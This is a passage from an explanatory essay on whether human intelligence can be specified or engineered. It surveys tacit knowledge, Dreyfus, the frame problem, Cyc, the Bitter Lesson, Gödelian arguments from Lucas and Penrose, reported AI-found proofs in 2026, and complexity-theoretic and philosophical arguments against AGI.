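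Failing to find such laws does not show that there are none. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. Its rules completely determined each reply, but he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict a new one.

Turing also estimated how long it would take to write a mind by hand. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage to pass as a person in a typed conversation, and he produced about a thousand digits of program a day:

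60 programmers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> digits

This allowed for no mistakes. Turing wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a simple program to simulate a child's mind and then teaching it. He therefore accepted that there might be too many rules to write, and thought a machine could get around this by learning.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known reason to think that experts cannot state their rules. He started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", a line that *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* traces to his book *The Tacit Dimension*. For example, most people can pick out a familiar face from a huge crowd but cannot explain how. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and argued that scientists also depend on it, in the hunches and informed guesses that lead to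 discoveries.

In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi discussed riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards the side of the fall, and the resulting turn pushes the bicycle upright. The curve needed depends on the angle of lean θ and the speed v:

curvature = g × tan θ ÷ v<sup>2</sup>

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the same lean requires a quarter of the curvature. Few cyclists know this, and learning the formula would not keep a beginner upright.

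Cyclists are experts who cannot state the rule they use to balance, but a physicist can write it in one line. The fact that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot report it, therefore does not show that it cannot be written down. It is harder to write down how to recognise a face. Nobody has found a short formula for it, and the programs that do it well use millions of numbers learned from photographs.

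### Dreyfus against the programmers

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most sustained attack on rule-based AI. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation hired him as a consultant to evaluate the AI research that Newell and Simon led there. Dreyfus concluded that the research had solved some specific problems but provided no insight into intelligence itself.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that early successes had misled researchers, who believed that intelligent activities differ only in complexity and so expected to program all of them. He listed three human abilities that their programs lacked. The first, "fringe consciousness", is the background awareness that lets a chess player notice a promising part of the board without counting through the moves. People can also tell what is essential to a problem before they start to work on it. Finally,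 they tolerate ambiguity, in that they can understand a remark well enough for their purpose without ruling out every other meaning.

On this basis Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four kinds. Programmers could handle two of them, simple learned associations and formal problems small enough to work through completely, such as noughts and crosses. The other two were complex formal problems, such as chess, and tasks that depend on meaning, such as translation. He argued that significant progress on these would require computers "of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only prototype.

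That forecast was wrong, since ordinary digital computers have beaten the world chess champion and now translate well. But Dreyfus was much closer to the truth about rules. Deep Blue won at chess by massive search, and translation programs learned from examples, so neither success came from programmers writing down how an expert does it.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that rules alone cannot tell people when to apply them. A driver who knows the rule "stop at red" must also know when it applies, because a police officer may be waving traffic through or an ambulance may need to pass. A second rule could cover these cases, but the driver would then need to know when to apply that rule, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress through skills they acquire by having bodies and growing up among other people. He added that a rule can describe behaviour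 without producing it, just as equations describe the motion of planets even though planets do not solve equations.

The regress shows that people cannot live by consciously applied rules alone, but it does not rule out rules at other levels. A machine follows rules without falling into the regress, because its processor carries out an instruction without consulting another instruction about how to do so. A neuron may respond to its inputs in much the same way. Ruling out rules at every level would take a formal proof of impossibility, which is a different kind of argument.

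AI researchers did not take the criticism well. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft reply, Seymour Papert of MIT accused Dreyfus of reviving an old game of inventing "curious arguments" about AI. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus later placed the dispute within a longer rivalry between two schools of AI. One used logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other simulated neurons, used statistics and studied learning. The Dreyfuses' objections to written rules apply mainly to the first school.

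### What stays the same when a mug moves

John McCarthy, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, and Patrick Hayes described a more technical difficulty in 1969, known as the frame problem. Suppose a programmer gives a kitchen robot these facts:

- The mug is on the table.
- The mug is red.
- The kettle is on the table.
- The radio is on.

The programmer also supplies a rule that if the robot moves an object to a place, the object is in that place afterwards. When the robot puts the mug on the shelf, it can derive from this rule that the mug is now on the shelf. But it cannot derive that the mug is still red, that the kettle is still on the table or that the radio is still playing. Those facts were true before the move, and the rule doesn't cover whether they are still true afterwards.

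The programmer can fill the gap by adding statements that moving an object does not change its colour, that moving a mug does not switch off a radio, and so on. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, this could take up to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them about properties that an action does not change.

A shorter solution is to assume that things stay as they are unless an action changes them. In 1991 the logician Ray Reiter gave this a precise form, with one rule for each property P:

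P is true after an action if the action makes P true, or if P was already true and the action does not make it false.

The robot then needs about 1,000 rules instead of 100,000. The default's exact wording matters because a looser version can fail. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott considered someone who loads a gun, waits and then shoots at a person. A program that only assumes as few changes as possible cannot determine whether the victim dies, or whether the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim lives. The death and the unloading each count as one change, so the rule does not favor the sensible outcome.

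Logicians have largely solved the frame problem for small worlds in which someone has listed everything that can change each property. Nobody can complete that list for a real kitchen, where moving the mug also moves the coffee in it and moving the table may unplug the radio. A person notices the radio's cable without checking every fact about the room, but Reiter's rule provides no way to do this. The frame problem is therefore stronger evidence that there are too many rules to write down than that no rules exist.

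### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer match an adult at draughts or on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Others later named this Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, because perception and movement have been evolving in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People see and walk without effort or awareness, so they can say little about how they do it. They reason slowly and deliberately, which makes the steps easier to report and therefore to program.

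Computing power is also part of the explanation, since a draughts program needs far less of it than vision does. Moravec estimated that a 1 MIPS computer was about a thousand times too slow to do the work of the retina alone. Even with a perfect written description of the retina, a researcher could not have simulated it in real time on such a machine.

Common sense is also easy for people and hard to program. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credits McCarthy with recognizing in 1959 that everyday reasoning concerns things so obvious that people struggle to specify them.

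### Cyc, the attempt to write down common sense

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down such rules in a project called Cyc. According to *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016), the original plan was for staff to spend ten years encoding the knowledge in 400 sample encyclopedia articles, along with everything a reader would already need to know to understand them.

This unwritten background mattered most. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat thought machines could not learn from text without such knowledge. If the police arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Lenat believed word statistics could not settle such cases, so his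 staff would write the first million rules by hand, and from the mid-1990s the program would use them to learn more by reading.

To find the rules, staff looked through random texts for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that the head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns do not. A staff member would then state the rule as generally as possible, perhaps that animals have heads, and add that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it with another horse.

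Such rules have exceptions, so Cyc treats most of them as true by default and only in certain contexts. For instance, you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, but the heart is visible during heart surgery. General rules also reduce the number of rules needed. Separate rules distinguishing each of 10,000 kinds of living thing from every other would number around 100 million. Cyc's staff instead used a single default rule that two groups in the biological classification do not overlap unless one belongs to the other.

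Lenat and Marcus also show how the program reasons. Someone sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Cyc would need rules like these:

1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
2. People love their children.
3. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
5. People smile when something makes them happy.

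In logical form, the second rule is:

∀x ∀y: (Person(x) ∧ Parent(x, y)) ⇒ Loves(x, y)

Here ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies", so the formula covers every human parent x and child y. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. It can then conclude that the person is probably smiling and list every step of the proof. The conclusion is probable rather than certain because some parents do not love their children.

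With millions of rules, a general method of this kind is too slow to be useful. Cyc therefore came to rely on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One stores chains of locations in advance, so the program can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of working it out. Lenat found that over a million queries in a row had reached the general method and timed out, and around 2013 the team switched it off without losing any answers. The staff thus had to keep writing new reasoners as well as writing down what people know.

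### What the rule-writing achieved

The goal changed as the project went on. Around 1990, *Cyc*, a progress report subtitled *toward programs with common sense*, described a knowledge base on the order of 10<sup>8</sup> rules. By 1995, Cyc had about a million rules after 100 person-years of work. By 2023, it had tens of millions after 2,000 person-years. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the final totals at 30 million rules and $200 million, or about $7 a rule.

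These figures also show that the work sped up little, from an average of about 10,000 rules per person-year up to 1995 to about 15,000 after that. If Cyc had started to learn by reading, as Lenat planned, the rate should have risen many times over. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Liu's conclusion that Lenat kept predicting a breakthrough that never came.

Cyc did find paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that it helped the Cleveland Clinic look for patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request for patients with a bacterial infection after a particular heart procedure, and the system was meant to give its reasons for each choice. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* reports that the CIA and Goldman Sachs also sought Cyc's help to prevent terrorism and detect insider trading.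 Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc early on, credits it with lasting ideas about how to represent context and reason at scale.

Davis took the customers' loyalty over 30 years as a sign that they were reasonably satisfied. But few outside researchers used Cyc, its team had published very few examples of what it could do, and most of the AI community saw it as an elaborate failure. Cyc was also hard to test. People had written its rules by hand, so nearly all of them were presumably true. A test would need to measure how much common sense was missing, and nobody has a full list to check against.

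Lenat replied that a count of rules understates what Cyc contains, since a single step of reasoning could produce tens of billions of new conclusions. He and Marcus also argued that the language models of 2023 gave plausible answers that might be wrong, while Cyc could trace each answer back to its sources. That is an advantage where mistakes do serious harm, but the original argument for writing the rules by hand still fails, because language models have now learned from text to handle pronouns like those in Lenat's police example.

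Assessments of Lenat's work since his death in 2023 have ranged from harsh to admiring. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, describes Lenat as the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work.

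Cyc's staff put millions of pieces of common sense into words, so people can apparently state at least some of this knowledge. The project may have failed because there is too much of it to write down, or because common sense does not consist of rules. It is impossible to tell which from this experiment, because nobody knows how many more rules would have been enough.

### Can psychology supply the specification?

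Cyc's staff mostly wrote down what people know, while psychologists have tried to specify the machinery that uses this knowledge. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), Newell complained that psychologists' experiments were not adding up to a theory. A psychologist would discover an effect and turn it into an either-or question, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. After more experiments, the field would move on to another effect. Newell listed dozens of effects and about two dozen such questions, and doubted that decades more such research would explain the mind. He wanted researchers to build complete models, including single programs that could perform many different tasks, so that each result would limit how they could explain the others.

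Cognitive architectures are attempts to do this. The two best known are Soar, which Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and ACT-R, by the psychologist John Anderson. Both represent skills as if-then rules. The program compares the "if" parts with the contents of a small working memory, chooses an action, and repeats. When Soar's rules do not determine what to do next, it treats the choice as a new problem, solves it, and stores the result as a new rule.

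ACT-R also predicts how quickly and reliably people remember things. The basic strength of a memory depends on how long ago the person used it, on each occasion:

B = ln(t<sub>1</sub><sup>−0.5</sup> + t<sub>2</sub><sup>−0.5</sup> + …)

Each t is the time in seconds since one use of the memory. A use 100 seconds ago adds 0.1 to the sum in brackets, and a use 10,000 seconds ago adds 0.01. Recent and frequent use therefore makes a memory stronger. Researchers can compare the predictions with people's response times and errors.

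In 2017, *A Standard Model of the Mind*, by Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, described what Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, had in common. In the model, working memory connects perception and movement with two long-term memories, one for facts and one for skills. The model chooses one deliberate action about every 50 milliseconds, and complex behaviour comes from long sequences of these choices. The three researchers acknowledged that it did not yet cover emotion, among other things.

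This is the closest psychology has come to the description that the Dartmouth proposal imagined, but it describes a mind with almost no knowledge, and an architecture can do very little until someone adds that knowledge. In the 1990s, a Soar program that flew simulated combat aircraft needed more than 5,000 hand-written rules for that one job. Perhaps people can write down the mind's basic machinery but must leave the rest to learning, much as Turing suggested with his child machine.

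### The Bitter Lesson and the replies

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn from rewards), draws a similar conclusion from 70 years of AI history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first and was satisfying to do. Progress then leveled off, and eventually a rival method overtook those programs by using far more computation for search or learning.

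Sutton's examples include chess, where massive search beat Kasparov, and Go, where search combined with learning succeeded 20 years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did more computation. Computer-vision programmers once wrote systems to look for edges and simple shapes, but trained networks have replaced those too. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so engineers should build in only the methods for discovering them. He thinks people should stop trying to write these contents down by hand, though he does not deny that they could be written down in principle.

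Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* finds that events have supported Sutton, above all in language, where general-purpose networks trained on huge amounts of text replaced systems built on linguists' rules. Chess supports him less clearly. Grandmasters helped Deep Blue's builders decide how it should score positions, and better programming later let Pocket Fritz play well with far less search.

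The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. *A Better Lesson* argues that learning moves human ingenuity elsewhere without removing it. Networks that label images work because their designers built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose the training method and label the examples. Where they leave something out, the system can make errors that no person would. One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign, although stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Brooks also objects to the cost and energy use of ever larger training runs.

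He is right that people still contribute knowledge, but they contribute much less than Cyc's staff did. The assumption that objects can appear anywhere applies to every picture, and it lets the network learn what a stop sign looks like, so nobody has to describe one. Despite this objection, a milder version of Sutton's lesson still holds: a few general assumptions are worth building in, but a catalogue of facts usually isn't.

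Lenat and Marcus would keep the catalogue and combine it with a language model, so that each could check the other. An answer from the model that no logical argument supports would be suspect, and so would a logical conclusion unlike anything people have written. Checking is a more modest job for written rules than producing intelligence, and it does not require a complete set. In 1995, one of Cyc's prototypes searched personnel records for people whose listed hiring dates came before their birth dates, or who were listed as their own emergency contacts. A program can catch those mistakes with a handful of rules, and if a rule is missing, it only fails to catch some other mistake.

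## Is there a proof that engineering cannot reproduce human intelligence?

The failure to write common sense down as rules leaves open whether a machine could have it. Several philosophers and scientists have tried to prove that machines cannot match human intelligence. Some argue that no computer program could match a human mind. Others accept that such a program exists but argue that no one could find it by learning from data. If either group is right, faster chips and better training methods cannot give a computer human intelligence.

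### Gödel's theorem and the step to minds

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them, precise enough that a machine can check every step. It is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in it.

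Gödel gave statements and proofs code numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also describe proofs. He then constructed a statement, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If G had a proof, the system could also prove that this proof exists, which is the denial of G. A consistent system cannot prove both a statement and its denial, so G has no proof and is therefore true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied this to people:

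1. Every machine is a physical instance of a formal system.
2. If the system is consistent and capable of simple arithmetic, the machine cannot prove the system's statement G.
3. A person can see that G is true.
4. Therefore no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Alan Turing had already proved a similar limit for computers, and Lucas could have used that simpler result. Looking back, Lucas (2003) explained that Gödel's theorem offered more because it also concerns truth: G is true as well as unprovable.

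### Can people know that they are consistent?

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that a person who studies the machine can prove only that G is true if the system is consistent. The machine can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent, and Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

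People can often judge whether a short list of axioms is consistent. But a formal system that captured everything a mathematician can prove might be as long as a description of a brain, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it contained a contradiction. Experts have misjudged much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a handful of axioms before Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that a person could be a machine without being able to find out which one.

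Lucas had already replied that people's contradictions are only mistakes, which they correct. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, yet people do not assert everything. However, correcting the mistakes that people notice does not guarantee consistency, and programmers can also build machines that withdraw statements. Turing himself suggested giving up consistency as the obvious way around Gödel's result, according to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022). The paper extends the incompleteness theorems to systems that can withdraw statements. Such a machine would still miss some truths if the statements it never withdrew were consistent, but nobody has shown that people miss none.

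*Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) makes a related objection to Lucas's argument. Before proving anything, a mathematician has to choose assumptions, and this informal step can go wrong. Lucas treats the machine as if it could only do the formal proof, but the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from choosing assumptions too.

Lucas's argument also compares an idealised mathematician with an idealised machine. A real mathematician proves a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and a computer can print any finite list. Lucas therefore has to imagine a mathematician with unlimited time and memory, and it is unclear what such a person could do.

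### Penrose's answer

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not establish truths using an algorithm that they could know to be sound, that is, to prove only true statements. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) describes his answer to the objection about consistency. Mathematicians believe that they are doing what they think they are doing, and are not blindly following some unfathomably complex algorithm. If they are right, their procedures should all be knowable, and they could check whether those procedures are sound.

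This still leaves two ways for a mathematician to be a machine. The mathematician's algorithm could be sound without anyone being able to know it, or it could be slightly unsound. Penrose found both implausible, but they have become easier to believe since engineers began training neural networks, which do mathematics using billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of principles.

Penrose's 1994 book also contains an argument that does not require anyone to inspect the algorithm. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes its central step, which runs roughly as follows:

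1. Suppose that I am the formal system F, and that I know my reasoning is sound.
2. Add the statement "I am F" to F, and call the result F′. Since I am sound, F′ must be sound too.
3. I can therefore see that the Gödel statement of F′ is true.
4. But I worked this out by assuming that I am F, which is reasoning available in F′, and F′ cannot prove its own Gödel statement.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

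The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the fault lies in the assumption that I know my reasoning is sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not I am a machine, so the contradiction cannot show that I am not one. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, the logician Peter Koellner argues that Penrose's reasoning has problems that are probably impossible to fix. The same paper points out that turning a machine's description into its Gödel statement is a mechanical procedure, although Penrose is trying to show that the person does something no machine can.

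Solomon Feferman, another logician, found technical errors in Penrose's treatment of the theorem. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), a survey of the debate, reports that most philosophers and logicians do not find the arguments fully convincing but disagree about where they go wrong. One can reject the proof without believing that minds are machines. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) mentions two expert critics of the proof who were convinced that human thought is superior.

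### What Gödel himself concluded

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve by any means. He believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he did not claim to have proved it. *The Code of Mathematics* notes that Lucas and Penrose went further and asserted that the mind is never mechanical. Their claim requires ruling out problems that people can never solve, and nobody knows how to do that.

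Even if the argument succeeded, it would not completely rule out engineering a mind. Lucas allowed that people might one day make something out of silicon that had a mind of its own. By his definition it would not be a machine, because it would not behave as a formal system, but that label would matter little to someone who only wanted to build it.

### The AI proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several checking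 programs. Three months before the announcement, a research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes.

In December Anthropic released Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving the points of a Hilbert space, an extension of ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator must map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude constructed one that does not. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) explains that the construction links larger and larger finite spaces, adjusts them slightly at each stage, and takes the limit.

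Neither proof conflicts with Gödel's theorem. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the Lean proof passed three separate checking programs and used only three standard axioms. The Lean proof is a derivation within one fixed formal system, and Gödel's theorem concerns statements that have no such derivation. Lucas and Penrose could accept both results, since they never denied that a machine could find a very hard proof.

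The results do refute a looser idea that people often draw from Gödel, that machines cannot make important mathematical discoveries because formal systems are incomplete. Until November, the Riemann hypothesis could have been true but unprovable in any standard system. It turned out to have a proof, and a machine found much of it. Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

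Alpöge admitted that he did not yet fully understand the parts that Claude had worked out. Mathematicians can accept the proof anyway because they trust Lean. That trust includes a belief that Lean's rules are consistent. If they are, Lean cannot prove it, so people are relying on the system in much the way Putnam described.

### A theorem about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) start from the opposite assumption, that cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. They claim to prove that finding one by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time required grows infeasibly fast as situations become more complex. If the time doubled with each additional bit needed to describe a situation, a 100-bit situation would take the supercomputer LineShine about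 18,000 years, at one operation per step.

Their formal problem, AI-by-Learning, concerns an imaginary engineer called Dr. Ingenia. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, a source that produces pairs of situations and human behaviours with certain probabilities. A string of n bits describes each situation s. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, a smaller set B<sub>s</sub> contains those that a person might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, that satisfies:

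probability that A(s) is in B<sub>s</sub> ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in a set, so the fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The program has to beat that rate by a margin, ε(n), that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If four of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If the margin is 1/n<sup>2</sup> and n is 100, a success rate of 25.01% is enough.

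Dr. Ingenia only needs a method whose probability of producing such a program is not vanishingly small. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues make her task easier than the real one so that their result will apply even more strongly to real engineers.

### How the proof works

The proof connects AI-by-Learning to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a source produces strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1. By assumption, either a short, fast program labels every string correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions about computation.

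Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run the learning method on them.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

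All these steps are fast if the learning method is fast. Since no fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance exists, no fast learning method can exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system made in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs greatly from a human mind, however impressive it looks. They add that engineers cannot avoid the result by building separate abilities and combining them, because that would also be a fast method for the whole.

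### Guerzhoy's reply

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues uses D in two senses. They introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction they let it be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. They have therefore shown that no method learns quickly from every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

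Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess, which exclude most of the patterns that an arbitrary source could produce. Guerzhoy compares the mistake of ignoring this structure to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of its general type are. That type may also include simple puzzles that a computer solves at once.

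The same proof would apply to tasks that computers have already learned. Replacing "human-like behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a collection of photographs, doesn't change the mathematics, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs years ago. The proof would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

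Language models provide further evidence against applying the theorem to human data. The theorem requires only slightly better performance than chance. If a model chooses among 50,000 word fragments, a random guess will match the human writer's choice about once in 50,000 tries. Current models do far better, even when the preceding text is very long. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail to meet even this low standard and that rigorous tests reveal the failure. Such tests do find behaviour unlike a person's, but a model can make large errors in some situations and still beat chance overall.

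Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms by hand, including cryptographic ones designed so that nobody can work backwards from the output. A learner that saw only the inputs and outputs might never discover the method. But people usually write down the intermediate steps, which would make learning much easier, and the training data may include code for the same algorithm. Without any of these clues, the task would be harder, but only because it would be artificial, like predicting messages encoded with a secret key.

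A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method that make it better at some problems than others. No method is best for every possible problem, but one with suitable assumptions can learn a particular kind of data quickly. Children learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, starting from a brain that evolution has shaped. A system with the right starting structure can therefore learn human behaviour. It is not yet known whether engineers can find a structure that works as well.

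*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) also shows why the choice of distribution matters. Its theorem concerns an AI system's average performance when how often each task occurs is unspecified. In the worst case, the system faces only the task it does worst, so its guaranteed average equals its score on that task. A system that did 99 tasks perfectly and scored zero on one would have a guaranteed average of zero. People would also fail this standard, so a useful claim about general intelligence has to specify which tasks count and how often they occur.

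### The later exchange

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in the same journal as van Rooij and colleagues' paper. That year, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* repeated the conclusion that people cannot realistically create AI systems with humans' general abilities in the limited time they have.

All claims of this kind rely on P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though a computer can check their solutions quickly. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) questions this assumption. Physical processes on Earth produced human beings. If producing human intelligence is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or human intelligence arose through an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy thinks doubting the conjecture would be more reasonable than believing in the accident.

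The argument from evolution works against anyone who claims that no physical process could produce human-level intelligence in a reasonable time. It is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues, who address imitating human behaviour from examples, because evolution did not have to match an existing target. But evolution does show that intelligence can arise without imitation, so even a valid theorem about imitation would leave other routes open.

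Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning from human data is tractable. Despite his objection, van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved that current methods must eventually reach human-level AI.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The mathematician and entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reject the assumption that van Rooij and colleagues grant. Their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argues that no adequate model of the mind is possible:

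1. To create general intelligence, engineers need a mathematical model of the human mind and brain that is accurate enough for a computer to emulate them.
2. The mind and brain form a complex system.
3. Nobody can model a complex system with the necessary accuracy.
4. Therefore artificial general intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if its parts change as they interact, its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and its future need not resemble its past statistically. A conversation is complex in this sense because any remark can change the subject, the mood or the meaning of what came before, so records of old conversations may be a poor guide to the next one. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, they apply this argument to language models, which they describe as merely computing the most likely sequence of symbols from frequent patterns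 in the training text.

A reviewer replied that the book shows at most that current mathematics cannot provide a perfect model. People may develop other kinds of theory, and a machine may not need a perfect model. This second reply damages premise 1, because a brain emulation only has to behave within the range expected of a brain. A system that engineers train to perform tasks needs no model of the brain at all.

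Recent evidence also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about conversation. In a 2019 paper, they argued on mathematical grounds that no machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version with five-minute text conversations, and judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. A longer test might have gone differently, but GPT-4.5 had no equations for human dialogue and still handled variety that Landgrebe and Smith had thought no machine could master.

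### Searle's Chinese room

In a 1980 thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. The thought experiment is often included among arguments against AI, although it does not concern what machines can do.

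1. A program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. Understanding requires knowing what symbols mean.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to provide their meaning.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding.

Critics mainly dispute premise 3. The best-known reply is that the person is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

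Searle assumes in the thought experiment that the room's answers are perfect, so he grants that a program could have general intelligence if that means the ability to perform the tasks people perform. He also thought that human brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could understand too.

### The case that a computer could do what a brain does

The general argument in favour of machine intelligence comes from physics:

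1. The brain is a physical system, and its behaviour depends entirely on physical processes.
2. A computer with enough time and memory can calculate the behaviour of any physical system as accurately as necessary.
3. To perform a task, a machine only has to produce suitable outputs from the inputs.
4. Therefore some computer program could perform the tasks that a brain performs.

Premise 1 is false if the mind is partly non-physical. Premise 2 is a form of the physical Church-Turing thesis, which Sandberg and Bostrom's case for brain emulation also depends on. The thesis is a claim about nature, so mathematics alone cannot prove it. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) states explicitly that a computer can carry out human cognition if cognition reduces to algorithms.

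Penrose denies premise 2. *The Code of Mathematics* describes his conjecture that the brain uses quantum mechanisms to exceed what a Turing machine can compute. This would require new physics that is not computable, because an ordinary computer can simulate quantum physics as currently understood, although often very slowly. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the new physics operates in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells.

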